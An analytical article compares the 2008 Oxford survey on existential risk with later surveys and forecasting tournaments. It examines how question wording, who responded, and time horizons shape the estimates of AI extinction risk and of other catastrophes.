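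There was also little else to cite. Among the estimates of total risk in Aird's list, only the survey and Metaculus give a group's views. The rest come from individual authors or, in one case, a careers organisation. When the forum user asked in 2018 whether there were other sources, Lewis, who worked at the institute that had published the survey, replied that he knew of none. Another commenter suggested photographs of a whiteboard on which FHI staff had written their guesses in 2014. The user admitted that the best support for the 10% figure was "an informal survey circulated at an x-risk conference in 2008".

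## Comparison with later surveys and with events since 2008

Since 2018, several larger groups have estimated the risk of extinction, some under much better conditions than a conference questionnaire allows. The largest of these surveys has a median of 5% for AI, which matches the 2008 figure but does not necessarily confirm it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. Of the respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

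### Why the matching 5% is not a replication

The two medians come from different questions. At Oxford, a mixed audience estimated the chance of extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. The 2023 respondents were AI researchers, and their question covered any AI advances, counted disempowerment as well as extinction, and had no deadline. Each change to the question makes the outcome more likely, so if the two groups had held the same beliefs, the 2023 median should have been higher. The AI researchers may have been less worried than the Oxford participants, or people may tend to answer "about 5%" to many different questions about AI and disaster.

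There is some evidence for the second explanation. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, even though this is only one way AI advances could lead to that result and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. A third group answered the original question with a 100-year limit, and their median was again 5%. The answers also barely changed in response to news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

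Round numbers make such matches more likely. People who are guessing often write 1%, 5% or 10%, so medians fall on the same few values. Of the 24 medians for separate risks in the 2008 table, nine are 5% or 10%.

Specialists in AI safety have given higher figures. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that each of two problems would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

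One commenter, who had collected many such estimates, was surprised at how much higher these results were than those of the 2008 survey. The 2008 question covered only extinction by superintelligent AI, but he guessed that its respondents would have considered this more than half of the total risk from AI. If so, the broader outcome asked about in 2021 explains only a little of the difference. Another commenter thought the 2008 survey was too old to be relevant.

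The estimates seem to have depended partly on who replied. Another team surveyed 75 people, many from the same organisations, and got a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first. MIRI's staff gave a median estimate of 70% on the question about AI systems not doing what people intended. The second team also offered a list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have encouraged low estimates.

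| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 2008 survey | Conference participants, number unknown | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| 2023 survey, any AI advances | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 2023 survey, inability to control AI | 661 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
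| 2023 survey, any AI advances | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 2021 survey, AI not acting as intended | 44 people working on AI risk | Drastic loss of the future's value | None | 30% |
| Second survey of AI risk researchers | 75 people | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% |
| Second survey of AI risk researchers | 75 people | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% |

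The 5% in the last row is a third match, for yet another outcome and period.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a much more elaborate method. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions, and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reports that participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Since nobody could collect a reward after extinction, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

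The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 9% and 20%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. The 2008 survey's 19% is about three times the experts' figure for extinction from all causes and 19 times the superforecasters'.

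| Extinction by 2100 | 2008 survey | Superforecasters, 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 5% | 0.38% | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.074% | 14 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.01% | 200 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0018% | 28 |
| Any cause | 19% | 1% | 19 |

The tournament also counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, so the difference would be slightly larger with identical definitions. AI ranks first among these risks in both columns, but the order of engineered pandemics and nuclear war is reversed.

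The tournament's figures deserve more weight as evidence of what a known group believed after careful thought. They are not clearly closer to the truth, because the experts and superforecasters never agreed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Self-selection remained a problem. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

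Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Their accuracy might be a sign of good judgment, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The wording of the questions may matter even more than the choice of people. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tournament's researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got estimates nearly a million times apart. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds. Specialists are probably less sensitive to how a question is asked, but nobody knows by how much.

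In a follow-up survey, the tournament's organisers also asked how much the risk depends on whether anyone builds very capable AI, which the 2008 form did not ask. Superforecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour across the economy, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

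Estimates from a newer panel also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is now about 800 million people, close to the 2008 survey's threshold of a billion, for which the median was 5%. That median lies between the two new ones, but one can't say whether the new experts are more worried without knowing how fast the Oxford respondents expected AI to develop.

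Other recent results are even harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts, the kind of exercise the Oxford policy workshop recommended in 2008. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused $100 billion in losses.

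### How far an audience can differ from a field

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard in March 2026 answered a version of the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin then questioned him. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the form both before and after. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The AI researchers' mean was 16.2% and their median was 5%.

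People who come to hear about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, but Kestin and Soares give other possible reasons for the gap. They had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise the estimate. The audience also chose from seven bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys. AI researchers may be a biased sample too, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career building it. The study can't separate these causes, so the 34-point gap can't be attributed to self-selection alone.

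The Harvard results help show whether the lectures influenced answers to the 2008 survey. After an hour of talk and discussion, the Harvard audience's mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The overall rise was much smaller than the gap that already separated the audience from AI researchers. At Oxford, too, the makeup of the audience may have affected the answers more than the lectures did, although four days of lectures could have had a larger effect than one hour. The Oxford audience was probably less extreme than Harvard's, because the conference covered many dangers and had no thesis in its title.

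The closest recent equivalent to the Oxford questionnaire is a February 2026 survey of attendees at a meeting for leaders in existential risk work. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median is not far above the 19% of 2008, but it also covers permanent disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle.

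Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for reasons behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people in AI and received 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with various statements, not for probabilities, so his results can't be compared directly with the 5%. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), agreement that the risks were overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

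The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek the arguments out. The Harvard results give some reason to doubt the first explanation, since people who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates before the event. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the less informed attendees were hardly typical of people who know little about the subject.

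Opinion among AI researchers may have changed since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, though, and wanting to slow down does not imply any particular probability of extinction.

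### What events have tested so far

The survey's forecasts run to 2100, but the world has already passed two of its lower thresholds. One is a million deaths in wars, for which the median estimate was a 98% chance. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly counts of deaths in armed conflict add up to well over a million since 2008, even though they leave out most deaths from hunger and disease. The respondents were right, but this was an easy forecast after the wars of the twentieth century.

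Countries have reported more than seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The survey's median estimates of the probability of a pandemic with at least a million deaths were 60% for a natural one and 30% for an engineered one. Scientists and governments still disagree about where the virus came from. The pandemic counts as natural if the virus passed to people from animals, and as engineered if someone had altered it in a laboratory. The survey form has no obvious place for an unaltered wild virus that escaped from a laboratory.

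If the first explanation is right, 60% looks rather low. At a constant rate, it means about a 1% chance each year, or only about an 11% chance of such a pandemic by the end of 2019. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more. Three in the 108 years before the survey is a rate of nearly 3% a year, which implies a chance of over 90% by 2100. Respondents may have given a lower figure because they expected better medicine to reduce the danger.

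These successes aren't a fair measure of the whole survey, because its forecasts run to 2100. Until then, a disaster that happens counts in a forecast's favour, but one that hasn't happened can't count against it, so someone who had given every disaster a 99% chance would also look accurate so far.

The 2022 tournament included questions with earlier deadlines, which allow a better test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

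Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had said that the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2070 would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction risk from AI, so faster progress is a reason for them to raise that estimate. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% or the 2008 survey's 5% is right. The organisers found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on long-term risk.

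The fact that humanity has survived since 2008 says very little about the 19%. If the risk is constant, the chance of extinction in the first 18 of the survey's 91.5 years is:

1 − 0.81^(18/91.5) ≈ 4%

If the respondents were right that the risk of extinction by 2100 was 19%, and that risk was spread evenly over the period, humanity had a 96% chance of surviving the first 18 years. If the true risk was 2%, the chance was about 99.6%. Someone who thought in 2008 that the two figures were equally likely, and has since seen humanity survive, should now give the higher one a probability of 49% instead of 50%.

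Even this small change is probably too large, because the Oxford respondents may well have expected most of the danger to come later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a survey that FHI helped to run, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which was itself still in the future.

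The tournament's participants gave separate figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which show how they spread the risk over the century. Superforecasters put total extinction risk at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100, so they placed only a hundredth of the century's risk in the first eight years and 70% of it after 2050. If the Oxford respondents had also placed a hundredth of their 19% in the first 18 years, they would have put the chance of extinction by now at about 0.2%, with almost all of the risk still ahead.
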